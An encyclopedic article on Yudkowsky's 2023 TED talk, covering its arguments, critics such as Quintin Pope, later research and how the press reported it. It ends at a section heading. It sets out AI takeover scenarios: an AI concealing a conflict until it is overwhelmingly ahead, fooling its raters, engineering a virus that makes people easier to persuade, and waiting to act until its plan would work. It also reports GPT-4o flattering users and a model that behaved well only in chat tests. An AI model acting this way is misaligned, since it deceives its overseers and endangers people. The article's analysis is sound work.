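# Eliezer Yudkowsky's TED 2023 talk on superintelligent AI and how it was received

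## How the talk came about and how it reached the public

On 18 April 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence, told the TED conference in Vancouver that AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. He spoke for six minutes and then took questions from Chris Anderson, the head of TED. TED released the recording online that July as "Will Superintelligent AI End the World?".

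Yudkowsky's argument concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms humans at essentially every intellectual task. No such system existed when he spoke. Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity at large, want. The problem arises because developers do not write out a modern AI's behaviour by hand. They use a long computation, called a training run, to adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well, but they cannot tell how the resulting system works by looking at those numbers. Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Yudkowsky holds that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would be misaligned, and that this would be enough to kill everyone.

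Yudkowsky dates his work on alignment to 2001. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the problem, and started LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and AI risk. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) ranked superintelligence as the most important issue in AI because the most value was at stake there, but added that his concern did not mean he expected it soon. But by 2023 he was writing that a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing.

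### From a cryptocurrency podcast to TIME

In February 2023 Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. ChatGPT had recently made AI a common topic of conversation, and the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, began by asking how worried people should be about it. He answered that ChatGPT itself was no cause for worry, since it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong, but he feared what the heavy investment in AI would eventually produce. In his scenario, a laboratory gets a much larger budget or finds a better algorithm, and its AI becomes able to write the next AI. The resulting system gains an immense technological lead over humanity without revealing that a fight has begun.

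The hosts abandoned their prepared agenda partway through. Adams recorded an opening warning that told listeners to skip the episode if they were not ready for an existential crisis. He also admitted that he wanted to refute the guest but didn't know enough to do it.

A milder public campaign on the same subject followed the next month. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause voluntarily. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect AI research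 in general or products already on the market. The letter is dated 22 March, but the press picked it up on the 29th, when Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count eventually passed 31,000.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In a TIME article on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that the field had taken more than 60 years to reach its present capabilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half that long. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training,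 lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

The airstrikes drew most of the anger, and Yudkowsky added two replies within two days. Some critics had said he was calling for violence. He answered that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, that lawful force differs from unlawful force, and that he had only been frank about what his proposal could involve. Others had read the article as a proposal for nuclear strikes. He had written that allied countries should run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs, and he explained that he meant the risk that a nuclear-armed country would retaliate after they bombed its datacentre with conventional weapons. He also conceded that an alliance threatening to strike countries that had not signed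 any agreement would be extraordinary, and said he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

The article made Yudkowsky known well beyond the people who already followed AI. It came up at a White House press briefing, and Business Insider described him as a researcher who had warned about AI since the early 2000s and was now calling to "shut it all down".

In a long interview recorded the day after the article appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Yudkowsky why he had published a proposal he expected to fail. Yudkowsky said he had indeed thought governments very unlikely to act. But friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry, when they heard about the danger, tended to think that maybe nobody should build such a thing. He had assumed that the idea of stopping had no popular support, and perhaps he was wrong. It then seemed to him foolish and undignified not even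 to try to say what ought to happen. He denied having any subtler strategy.

Patel objected that calling for a halt while the systems were still harmless might sound like crying wolf, and asked whether it would be wiser to wait for a GPT-6. Yudkowsky distrusted such political timing. He said that by then businesses might have built AI into everything, making a halt harder both politically and technically. He added that training algorithms would keep improving under any limit on computing power, so a later limit would leave less time before the dangerous systems arrived.

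Yudkowsky had little evidence about the public, and acknowledged that he was relying on reports and rumours from friends. When asked whether anyone in government had been in touch in a way that showed they understood the problem, he said no. Still, his belief that outsiders were easier to reach than insiders is a plausible reason for accepting TED's invitation at very short notice, and he returned to that belief near the end of the talk.

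### Four days' notice

The TED audience differed somewhat from what Yudkowsky's friends had described. Leberecht (2023), who attended, put the number of attendees at 1,800 in the essay *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI* and called many of them staunch technological optimists. The conference ran from 17 to 21 April with the theme "Possibility", and its second session, on the Tuesday, was about AI.

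Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) describes each talk in that session. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, opened by demonstrating new add-ons for ChatGPT. In one demonstration, which Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) also describes, the program suggested a meal, produced a picture of it, filled a shopping list and posted the list on Twitter. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, then spoke about how badly such systems fail at common sense. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the current approach to AI, warned of AI-generated misinformation and proposed a global regulatory body. Yudkowsky spoke next, followed by Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, who argued that the United States and its allies had to bring AI into their armed forces before their rivals did. Sal Khan of Khan Academy closed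 the session by presenting an AI tutor for schoolchildren.

Yudkowsky was a late addition. According to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, a report from the room, Anderson introduced him by saying that Yudkowsky had been invited only days before, to add an even more urgent voice to the discussion. Yudkowsky opened by saying that things were moving so fast in AI that he "was suddenly told on Friday" that he needed to be there, which was why he had no slides and only six minutes. He spoke on Tuesday, 18 April, so that Friday would have been 14 April, leaving him four days to write the talk and get to Vancouver.

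Much of the talk was therefore material he had used before. The TIME article already contained the comparison with losing to a chess program, the description of AI models as huge arrays of numbers that nobody understands, and the point that humanity would get no second attempt.

Neither Anderson nor TED seems to have published a fuller account of why they wanted him, so the rest is inference. The pause letter and the TIME article had both appeared less than three weeks earlier, which suggests that they had something to do with it. The make-up of the session suggests another reason. Its other two critics, Choi and Marcus, mainly attacked AI for being unreliable and easy to misuse. Neither was there to argue that the companies would succeed in building something far smarter than people and that everyone would die as a result. A year later, in *TED, AI, and the test of time*, Marcus (2024) credited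 TED with finding room for "AI's darkest pessimist" at a generally optimistic conference. Marcus was giving a fellow speaker's impression, though, and did not choose the line-up.

The short notice shows in the length of Yudkowsky's talk. His video lasts 10 minutes 32 seconds, compared with 30 minutes for Brockman's, 16 for Choi's and 14 for Marcus's on TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist. His prepared talk ends before the six-minute mark, and he spends the rest of the video answering Anderson's questions, so nearly half of it is unscripted.

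### The leak and the official release

At first only people with paid access to the conference website could watch the talk. Around 7 May, a YouTube channel called TEDxKanke posted it under the title "Unleashing the Power of Artificial Intelligence", although the talk predicted human extinction. bayesed (2023), in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, shared the link on LessWrong along with a tweet in which Yudkowsky said a TEDx account had released his "Sudden Unexpected TED Talk" early. It is unclear how the channel got the file, but an accident seems the most likely explanation. The video soon went private, but a copy stayed up on a file-sharing site.

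Many who saw the talk in those days thought it came from a TEDx event. TED chooses the speakers for its own conference, whereas local groups organise TEDx events independently under licence, and their talks have a much more uneven reputation. Everything a casual viewer could see on YouTube pointed to TEDx. The channel had TEDx in its name, the text under the video was a biography of Yudkowsky, and TED had not yet posted its own version. TEDxKanke, a group in India, had also held an AI-themed session not long before. Viewers who looked further found Yudkowsky on the programme of the Vancouver conference, on dates that matched his tweets. At least one person who had called it a TEDx talk, going only by the channel's name, retracted the claim. Supporters of Yudkowsky's cause minded the mix-up because they had hoped TED's authority would lend weight to the argument.

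TED released the official version on 11 July, twelve weeks after the event, and issued it the same day as an episode of its podcast TED Talks Daily. The notes to the episode, Yudkowsky's *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023), call the talk "fiery" and say that superintelligent AI "could probably kill us all", which is softer than Yudkowsky's own wording.

Other talks from the session reached the public much sooner. A LessWrong post of 23 April, *A great talk for AI noobs (according to an AI noob)* (2023), recommended Brockman's to beginners, and the podcast version of Choi's *Why AI is incredibly smart and shockingly stupid* (2023) appeared on 28 April. TED spreads its releases over the months after a conference, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had doubts about Yudkowsky's talk. But people without access to the conference site could watch only the leaked copy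 for most of the spring and early summer, while the argument over the pause letter was still fresh.

No reliable, dated view count turned up for the official video, either on YouTube or on TED's site. The only dated figure for the session is for Marcus's *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), which had 1,519,061 views on TED's site as of 27 July 2024. That gives a sense of how many views a talk from the session could get there in fifteen months, but it can't be used to estimate the views for Yudkowsky's talk, which came out later and under a more alarming title.

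## What the talk argued and what Chris Anderson asked

Yudkowsky began by saying that he had more or less founded the field of AI alignment two decades earlier, when nobody else found it rewarding enough to work on. He had wanted to start early so that people would be in less of a rush later, and he believed he had failed. He then argued, starting from how little anyone understands about present AI systems, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

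### From opaque models to a single attempt

Yudkowsky told the audience that nobody knows how modern AI systems do what they do, and that developers train them until they "inexplicably start working". He argued that companies will keep scaling these systems up until one of them produces something smarter than humanity. He said nobody could calculate when, but his "wild guess" was that it would take "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". The transformer is the 2017 network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. His range included zero because he thought existing methods might already be enough, given more computing power.

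Not knowing how a model works removes a safeguard, because developers who can't read its aims from its numbers have to judge it by its behaviour. Not knowing how something works doesn't make it dangerous, though. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it worked.

Yudkowsky then said that there was no scientific consensus on how things would go well, no hopeful account that had survived sceptical examination, and no engineering plan solid enough for him to criticise. It is reasonable to ask the builders for such a plan, but the lack of one is far from showing that everyone will die. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a longer statement of the same case, cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for support. Hinton said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he put the existential threat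 at more than 50%. Both figures are alarming, but they are less certain than Yudkowsky's claim to the TED audience that if people actually tried to do this in real life, "we are all going to die".

Yudkowsky then turned to how companies make their models behave. People, or another AI system, give the model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training makes well-rated answers more likely. When the raters are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He said this does not produce a mind that wants nice things in a way that carries over when the AI is smarter than its trainers.

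He had no time to explain why, so he told the audience to search for his "List of Lethalities". The essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, is on MIRI's website and gives several reasons. Trainers can't let a system try to kill them and then give it a low rating, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Ratings also depend only on what a system does, so a system that shares the raters' aims and one that has merely worked out what they like can get the same rating for the same answer. And raters make predictable mistakes, so a system that learned their ratings perfectly would learn that fooling them gets higher ratings. Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured only leaving descendants but produced people who invented contraception.

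He said the audience could worry without accepting any of this. They only had to expect that things would not go well on the "first really serious, really critical try", because an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous would differ in meaningful ways from earlier ones. Researchers can't learn from a failure that kills them, though he grants in the essay that they can learn plenty from weaker systems.

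Yudkowsky expected people to solve the problem if they had unlimited time and unlimited retries. In the essay, he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple methods that turned out to work, and guesses that people could use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also writes that he would accept an AI that carried out some hugely useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

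The retry argument depends on how suddenly the danger arrives. If AI systems gain power gradually, they might first cause serious but survivable accidents that people could learn from. Yudkowsky answers in the essay that some problems appear only late. A system has little reason to act on a plan to overpower its makers until it expects the plan to work, so a long record of small failures might not include the fatal one. This forecast is plausible, but the talk gave no evidence for it.

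### Losing to Stockfish

Yudkowsky predicted that humanity would end up facing something smarter than itself that did not want anything people would recognise as valuable. He could not say how the conflict would go, and compared this to playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. He could not predict its every move, because then he could play that well himself, but he could predict that it would win.

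*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, sets out the reasoning more carefully, using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, such as 5% each if it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

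The difference comes from knowing how Deep Blue selects moves. It plays a move x only if EU(x) > EU(y) for every alternative y, where EU is the program's estimate of its chance of winning. A surprising move by Deep Blue should therefore lower your estimate of your own chances, because its search has probably found something you missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

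You can predict that you would lose to Stockfish only because you know it is trying to win and is playing against you. If it were playing for you, you would predict a win by the same reasoning. The example supports a claim about how a conflict with a superintelligence would end, but it gives no reason to expect a conflict. That requires the separate premise that the AI's goals clash with human ones. In the talk, almost the only support for that premise is the brief remark about thumbs-up training.

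Chess is also unusual in giving both sides equal forces. The pseudonymous blogger titotal tested unequal forces in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* titotal, an ordinary amateur player, had an estimated 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish in a normal game. titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without its two bishops. When Stockfish was missing only one rook, titotal needed about fifty games to get one win.

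titotal concluded that people might defeat a smarter AI if they discovered it early, while it still depended on them for electricity and servers. But the real world also has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which titotal admits all favour the more intelligent side. And Yudkowsky's scenario on Bankless was of an AI that hides the conflict until it has an overwhelming lead.

The material advantage that let the amateur beat Stockfish may not be enough against LeelaPieceOdds, a later chess engine, which makes those wins less reassuring. Its developers trained it specifically to play with missing pieces against networks that imitate human players, so it has learned to exploit human mistakes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* charts its games against people on the website Lichess, with handicaps ranging from two missing knights to a missing queen and both rooks. The author, who also plays against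 it, reports that it overcomes its handicap more often than not, but suspects that the statistics make it look stronger than it is. One near-beginner beat it after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

### The proposed ban

Yudkowsky said he had no realistic plan. His "best bad take" was an international coalition banning large AI training runs, with "extreme and extraordinary measures" to make the ban effective everywhere. These included tracking all GPU sales, monitoring all datacentres, and being willing to risk "a shooting conflict between nations" to destroy an unmonitored datacentre in a country that had not signed. He said he did not expect this to happen and expected everyone to die. But he did not think it was his place to decide alone that humanity would choose to die, and so not bother to warn anyone.

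In the talk, Yudkowsky didn't say how large a training run would have to be to fall under the ban, or how long the ban would last. He also left out the TIME article's provision for lowering the limit as algorithms improved. By his own account, that omission matters, because he had written in *List of Lethalities* that restraint by the most powerful actors only delays the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. A ban on large runs would therefore cause a delay, and he didn't tell the TED audience how to use it. He had told Patel that a few years would not be enough to solve alignment, and that he hoped for something like enhancing human intelligence.

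The more likely the catastrophe is, the more risk of war such a ban could justify. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty can accept a lot of risk, but someone who puts the danger at a few per cent might support the monitoring and still refuse to bomb a datacentre.

### Anderson's four questions

Chris Anderson first asked for one or two ways an AI could get from the internet to controlling things in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered with another comparison. Even if people in the 11th century received the plans for an air conditioner and managed to build it, the cold air would surprise them, because the machine uses a relation between temperature and pressure that they did not know.

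Here the difficulty goes beyond the one in the chess example, because a player who loses to Stockfish at least knows all the rules, whereas a superintelligence might use rules that people haven't discovered. *Strong uncontainability*, which discusses the same example, also argues against applying it everywhere. Chemists understand chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no mind, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The comparison is most convincing in areas that people understand poorly, such as the human brain, which was Yudkowsky's first suggestion.

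He suggested that an AI could be extremely persuasive, or could make a virus that causes a cold and then a slight neurological change that makes people easier to persuade. It might design new forms of life, or build machinery tougher than biology's, held together by covalent bonds (strong bonds in which atoms share electrons) instead of the "static cling" he said proteins rely on. This chemistry was loose, because covalent bonds link the whole chain of a protein and the weaker forces mostly help it fold and keep its shape. The mistake weakens one of the few concrete examples he gave, though it doesn't refute the general claim that better molecular machines are possible.

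Anderson then asked whether such a devious path was really likely. Yudkowsky replied, "Which part? That they're smarter than I am? Absolutely." His reply addressed the AIs' intelligence, not the likelihood of the path. Anderson did not press the point, so the audience never heard how probable Yudkowsky thought any particular path was.

Instead, Anderson asked why an AI would want to go in that direction, since it has no envy, jealousy or anger. The chess example had not explained this. Yudkowsky said that almost any of the strange goals that might come out of thumbs-up training would lead there. In his example, if an AI wants to make tiny molecular squiggles, even as only one of its goals, and more squiggles are always better, it will keep wanting more material. It could kill everyone as a side effect of using that material, by using up all the chemical energy on Earth, or to stop people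 from building a rival superintelligence.

He compared this to people who would always welcome more galaxies full of happy life. The argument doesn't depend on the AI hating people, which answers Anderson's point about emotions. But it does assume that training produces a system with goals about the world, that at least one of those goals has no limit, and that concern for people doesn't outweigh that goal. The second assumption matters because an AI that stopped after making a thousand squiggles would be much less of a threat.

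In his last question, Anderson said some people in AI feared that Yudkowsky could become a very destructive figure, and asked whether he drew a line or thought anything was justified to prevent the outcome he described. Yudkowsky said he did not think that "anything" would work, and that stopping AI would take governments and international agreements. He said he had not proposed that individuals use violence, and that the "killer argument" against it was that it would not work. He gave only this practical reason on stage, not a moral one, so his answer rules out individual attacks only for people who agree that they would fail.

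In the same answer he repeated his claim that international agreements ultimately rest on force, which he said would apply to countries that sign and, as a more extreme measure, to countries that don't. One viewer called this false, arguing that most agreements on trade, climate and even nuclear disarmament have no threat of force behind them, and that countries keep to them because they want good relations and expect others to retaliate in kind if they break them.

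The objection describes most treaties correctly. Yudkowsky could reply that retaliation in kind works only if someone is left to retaliate, and he thinks a single forbidden training run might leave nobody. But that reply argues for treating this treaty differently from others, and it depends on his premises about AI. Countries that never signed are a harder case, since a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. Bombing their datacentres would impose the agreement on them, and comparisons with ordinary treaty enforcement do little to justify that.

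### Quintin Pope's objections

A month before the talk, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope had published a long reply to the Bankless interview, where Yudkowsky had made many of the same arguments. Pope, who put the chance of doom at around 5%, thought the comparison with evolution was mistaken. He argued that evolution shapes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, but has almost no direct influence on what a particular brain learns and values. Training an AI changes the numbers that store what the system has learned, so developers have much more direct influence on its values.

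Pope also argued that contraception is a poor example of training that fails in new conditions, because modern people grew up in the modern environment and learned from it, rather than arriving in it as ancient people. Their ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness to care about, whereas an AI trained on human writing is constantly exposed to human values.

Pope's second criticism, which bears directly on the squiggles, was that training a system to do something well does not make it want that thing. He argued that a language model predicts text but doesn't look for ways to make text easier to predict, just as water runs downhill without trying to dig its lakes deeper. In 2001 the researcher Bill Hibbard had proposed building AI that learned to value human happiness from signs such as smiles, and Yudkowsky had objected that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley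 faces. Pope also doubted that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he thought the smiley-face prediction rested on untested beliefs about powerful minds.

He also questioned Yudkowsky's sense of what works on a first try. Yudkowsky had once assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to produce images, must have failed at first. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they worked within a day. The example shows that Yudkowsky can overestimate the difficulty of a technical problem, though Goodfellow could have tried again if his image generator had failed.

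Yudkowsky's first response was "This is kinda long", and he asked Pope for his strongest point. He also wondered why anyone would answer an unscripted podcast for beginners instead of an item from *List of Lethalities*. Pope replied that he had already done so in an earlier, far less noticed post about the evolution argument. He said he most wanted an answer on evolution, but was surest of his point about Yudkowsky's claim that current AI does not improve itself.

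Yudkowsky replied that Pope had "completely misunderstood" his point about self-improvement. He had meant only that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope accepted the correction and added it to his post, but argued that the corrected claim was also wrong, because developers could train a model continuously and simply choose not to. Yudkowsky had not used the self-improvement point at TED, and the exchange did not advance the argument about evolution. His closest answer to that argument is in *List of Lethalities*, where he anticipated the objection that AI training differs from evolution. He wrote that evolution is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence, and that it went wrong. A single case is limited evidence, though Pope has no example of a superintelligence turning out well.

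### Approval training since the talk

An OpenAI update in April 2025 was an unusually direct test of the remark about thumbs-up training. It made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

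This supports Yudkowsky's point that approval is an unreliable guide to what is good for people. But the model was doing roughly what the ratings had encouraged, so the case is weaker evidence for his further claim that good behaviour learned in training will break down in new conditions. OpenAI also began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it, the kind of second chance he thinks people won't get with a superintelligence.

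Other research bears more closely on that further claim. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers applied standard RLHF to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of just answering. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding models for beneficial traits led to "meaningful alignment generalization", meaning the improvement carried over to other situations. So training can fail to carry over, as Yudkowsky said, but better training seems to carry over further. This fits Pope's view that developers can make progress with present methods.

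*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that harmful chatbot behaviour is rare and recognisably human, rather than a sign of "alien drives". A chatbot that turns antisemitic, for example, is copying something people do. This counts against the squiggles as a description of current models, though an AI with human vices and superhuman abilities would hardly be safe.

None of these results can settle what a superintelligence would do, because they come from systems that people can still test, retrain and withdraw. Yudkowsky expects some of the worst problems to stay hidden until people can no longer do this, so good behaviour today does little to change his mind. He acknowledges in *List of Lethalities* that researchers could provoke such problems early and study them in weaker systems. For that to be enough, they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce each one realistically,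 and find solutions that still worked on a far more capable AI.

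## How the audience and the press responded

Yudkowsky's talk can't have caused all the unease in the room, because his audience of about 1,800 had heard reasons to worry about AI before he came on stage. Axios' *Postcard from an AI-centric TED* (2023) describes a demonstration on the Monday by Tom Graham, whose company Metaphysic makes AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. Graham's voice and then his face turned into Chris Anderson's on the video screens. "We build this stuff and I'm worried," Graham said. MediaPost described the normally passionate crowd as "a little anxious" by Tuesday's session.

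### Laughter and applause

Some of the audience laughed during the talk and many stood to applaud it, according to people who watched the leaked recording. One viewer described uncomfortable laughter and "a pretty enthusiastic standing ovation", and another saw most people applauding and many standing. The writers who covered the conference mention neither the laughter nor the ovation, though Leberecht recalled "astonished faces". Cool Hunting noted that a handful of people stood for Greg Brockman and reported no ovation for Yudkowsky, but its paragraph on him doesn't mention the audience, so this is weak evidence against the viewers' accounts.

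Viewers disagreed about why the audience laughed. One heard disbelief, and wondered whether the gap between Yudkowsky's knowledge and his listeners' was so wide that they found the whole situation absurd. Another heard discomfort, and argued that people laugh at a danger they can't ignore but don't want to act on, to reassure themselves that they are safe. A third thought people were laughing at jokes, and that Yudkowsky had not had time to work out the pauses an ordinary TED speaker would have left for the laughs.

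The script supports the third view for at least some of the laughs. Yudkowsky imagined a researcher saying "ha-ha, whoops, that sure didn't work" about a superintelligence, and he ended by thanking people for coming to his "brief TED talk", a play on an internet catchphrase. One laugh can be matched to an exact moment during the questions, when he said AIs would absolutely be smarter than he was and pulled a stupid face. Still, people can laugh at a joke because they are nervous. Earlier in the session, Brockman said OpenAI had feared that people would use its models mainly for misinformation, but that the most common abuse turned out to be Viagra spam. MediaPost reported that the audience "laughed nervously".

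The applause is also hard to interpret. One viewer attributed it to Yudkowsky's sincerity, because he showed raw emotion, spoke bluntly and didn't seem to be after status. Another thought people were applauding him for trying to save humanity, and found that hopeful. A third was disturbed that anyone could applaud such a warning so enthusiastically. Respect for his sincerity seems the safer explanation, because the same audience had applauded Brockman's optimistic account of ChatGPT about an hour earlier and can't have fully agreed with both men. The applause at the end of the prepared talk also came before Anderson had asked him any questions.

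### Two shows of hands

Axios reported that on the Tuesday of the conference, most of the TED audience said by a show of hands that AI excited them, and most also said that it scared them, so some people must have raised their hands both times. Axios gave no count and did not say whether the poll came before or after Yudkowsky spoke. Those who were scared may have been thinking of deepfakes or losing their jobs rather than extinction.

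The other poll was the next day, at a private dinner about AI that Leberecht attended with about 150 guests. The host asked who was "only concerned" about AI, and one person raised a hand. When he asked who was "only excited", half the room did. Slightly under half chose neither, presumably because they felt some of both.

Half of these guests seem not to have accepted Yudkowsky's forecast, since anyone who had could hardly have called themselves "only excited". But they may not all have heard the talk, and nobody had polled them before it. They were also a small group at a dinner about AI, answering in front of one another. After the second vote, Leberecht told the one worried guest, who was sitting next to him, "now I'm only concerned, too", apparently because the other guests' enthusiasm had alarmed him more than the talk had.

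### What the press reported

Yudkowsky got little space in the coverage. Axios gave him three bullet points and made him the only speaker under the heading "Sounding the alarm". It listed Brockman and Sal Khan under the positive case, and Yejin Choi and Alexandr Wang under "a mixed bag". *Good, Bad of Artificial Intelligence Discussed at TED Conference* (2023), from the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), put him last, after Graham, Khan, Anderson and Choi, with a two-sentence introduction and one quotation. MediaPost gave him two paragraphs and presented him as more fearful than Gary Marcus. Cool Hunting covered the speakers in order and gave him one paragraph between Marcus and Wang.

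VC Cafe (2023), the blog of an investor who attended, called Yudkowsky's "perhaps the most controversial talk" but summarised it in one sentence, within a list of AI's risks that also cited Choi, Marcus and Graham. It added that he read the talk from his phone. TIME's profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky* later mentioned the talk only in passing, as part of a "media blitz" that also included the podcast of the Republican congressman Dan Crenshaw.

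Most of these reports included Yudkowsky's prediction that AI could kill everyone, but little of his reasoning. Axios and MediaPost both included his point that people would not get to learn from their mistakes. None of the conference reports mentioned the chess comparison, the thumbs-up training or the molecular squiggles, so readers did not learn why he thought an AI would want to kill everyone.

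Axios also made him sound more certain about the timing and less certain about the outcome. It referred to the "imminent arrival" of superhuman machines, although he had told the audience that nobody could calculate when they would arrive. It reported that he called the risk of extinction high, when he had said he expected everyone to die.

MediaPost and VC Cafe both wrote that superintelligent AI "could probably kill us all". The same words appear in TED's July description of Yudkowsky's talk. VC Cafe published its post a few weeks after the conference, so TED had probably circulated a similar summary by then. If so, the milder wording came from the organisers.

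Cool Hunting left out his prediction that everyone would die. It concentrated on his view that a six-month pause would not be enough, which the other reports omitted, and explained the open letter he was responding to. It also said he had warned that AIs could create biological and chemical weapons, manipulate governments and influence people with false information. Yudkowsky mentioned an engineered virus and extreme powers of persuasion when Anderson pressed him for examples. But he said nothing about chemical weapons, governments or false information, the last of which was Marcus's subject. Cool Hunting's account makes him seem to have much the same worries as the other critics, but to a greater degree.

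### The missing proposal

None of the conference reports mentioned Yudkowsky's proposed international ban on large training runs or his willingness to risk war to enforce it. Axios came closest, reporting that he "argues modern AI development needs to be shut down", but it didn't say who would shut it down or how.

Lack of space only partly explains why these reports passed over Yudkowsky's proposal. MediaPost quoted Marcus's plan for a global regulatory body, and Axios quoted Wang's call to use AI for military purposes. VC Cafe complained that the conference had offered "no real answers" to the risks of AI, beyond a sense that the industry should agree on an ethical code and help regulators set limits. Yudkowsky had offered an answer, though an extreme one, and he made it easy to ignore by saying that he had no realistic plan and did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal.

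The omission probably spared the talk some of the anger that the TIME article had drawn over airstrikes. But people who knew the talk only from these reports got a prediction of disaster and no suggestion for preventing it. VOA described Yudkowsky as pessimistic about "any type of safeguards", though he was asking for stricter controls than anyone else in the session. The reports also left out Anderson's question about whether Yudkowsky could become a destructive figure.

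### Quotations that differ from the transcript

Several quotations do not match the recording.

| Source | Quotation as printed | Wording in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | "I suspect we could figure out" | "I expect we could figure it out" |
| Cool Hunting | "with the gravitas we need" | "with remotely the level of seriousness that would be required" |
| Cool Hunting | "with a six-month moratorium on AI development" | "in six months, given a six-month moratorium" |
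| VOA | "I think we all end up dead" | No such sentence; the nearest is "expecting that we all just die" |
| MediaPost | "try again. I think we all end up dead" | "try again because everyone is already dead" |
| Leberecht | "We're all going to die" | "we are all going to die", after a clause beginning with "if" |

Cool Hunting's versions keep Yudkowsky's meaning and look like a reporter's notes. If he had departed from his script on stage, the recording would show it unless TED had edited those lines. The word "suspect" is harder to explain because both Axios and MediaPost printed it. Perhaps both reporters heard it correctly and the transcription software made an error, or perhaps MediaPost copied Axios. Either way, the change hardly affects his meaning.

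VOA's quotation most likely comes from an interview. Its reporter photographed Yudkowsky, Khan and Choi himself, and the full quotation is much looser than the prepared talk, with phrases like "stuff smarter than us". MediaPost joined the last sentence of that quotation to a line from the talk, as though Yudkowsky had said them together. It also printed a remark by Anderson that appears in VOA's report, so it either borrowed from VOA or had access to the same interviews.

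The missing "if" in Leberecht's quotation matters more, because leaving it out makes the outcome sound inevitable. Yudkowsky said everyone would die if people actually tried to build a superintelligence, and he proposed stopping them from trying. Leberecht did have Yudkowsky's forecast right, since Yudkowsky also said he expected everyone to die.

Leberecht's essay treats Yudkowsky's prediction rather like fate. It takes its title, *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, from Yudkowsky's line and describes him as a doomsayer who seemed to be grieving already. Leberecht was harder on the enthusiasts. He found none of the AI creators on stage particularly trustworthy and thought their concern was casual, perhaps because they had money at stake. But he took Yudkowsky's point that nobody understands these systems as a reason to prefer a mystical view of AI to a scientific one. Yudkowsky had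 drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, complaining that there was no real engineering plan for survival.

The essay ends with grief and the acceptance of death. It quotes another TED speaker, Alua Arthur, who supports dying people and their families as a death doula and reminded the audience that "we are all dying". Arthur was talking about a death nobody can avoid, whereas Yudkowsky had ended his talk by hoping that humanity "wakes up one morning and decides to live".

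### Marcus's review a year later

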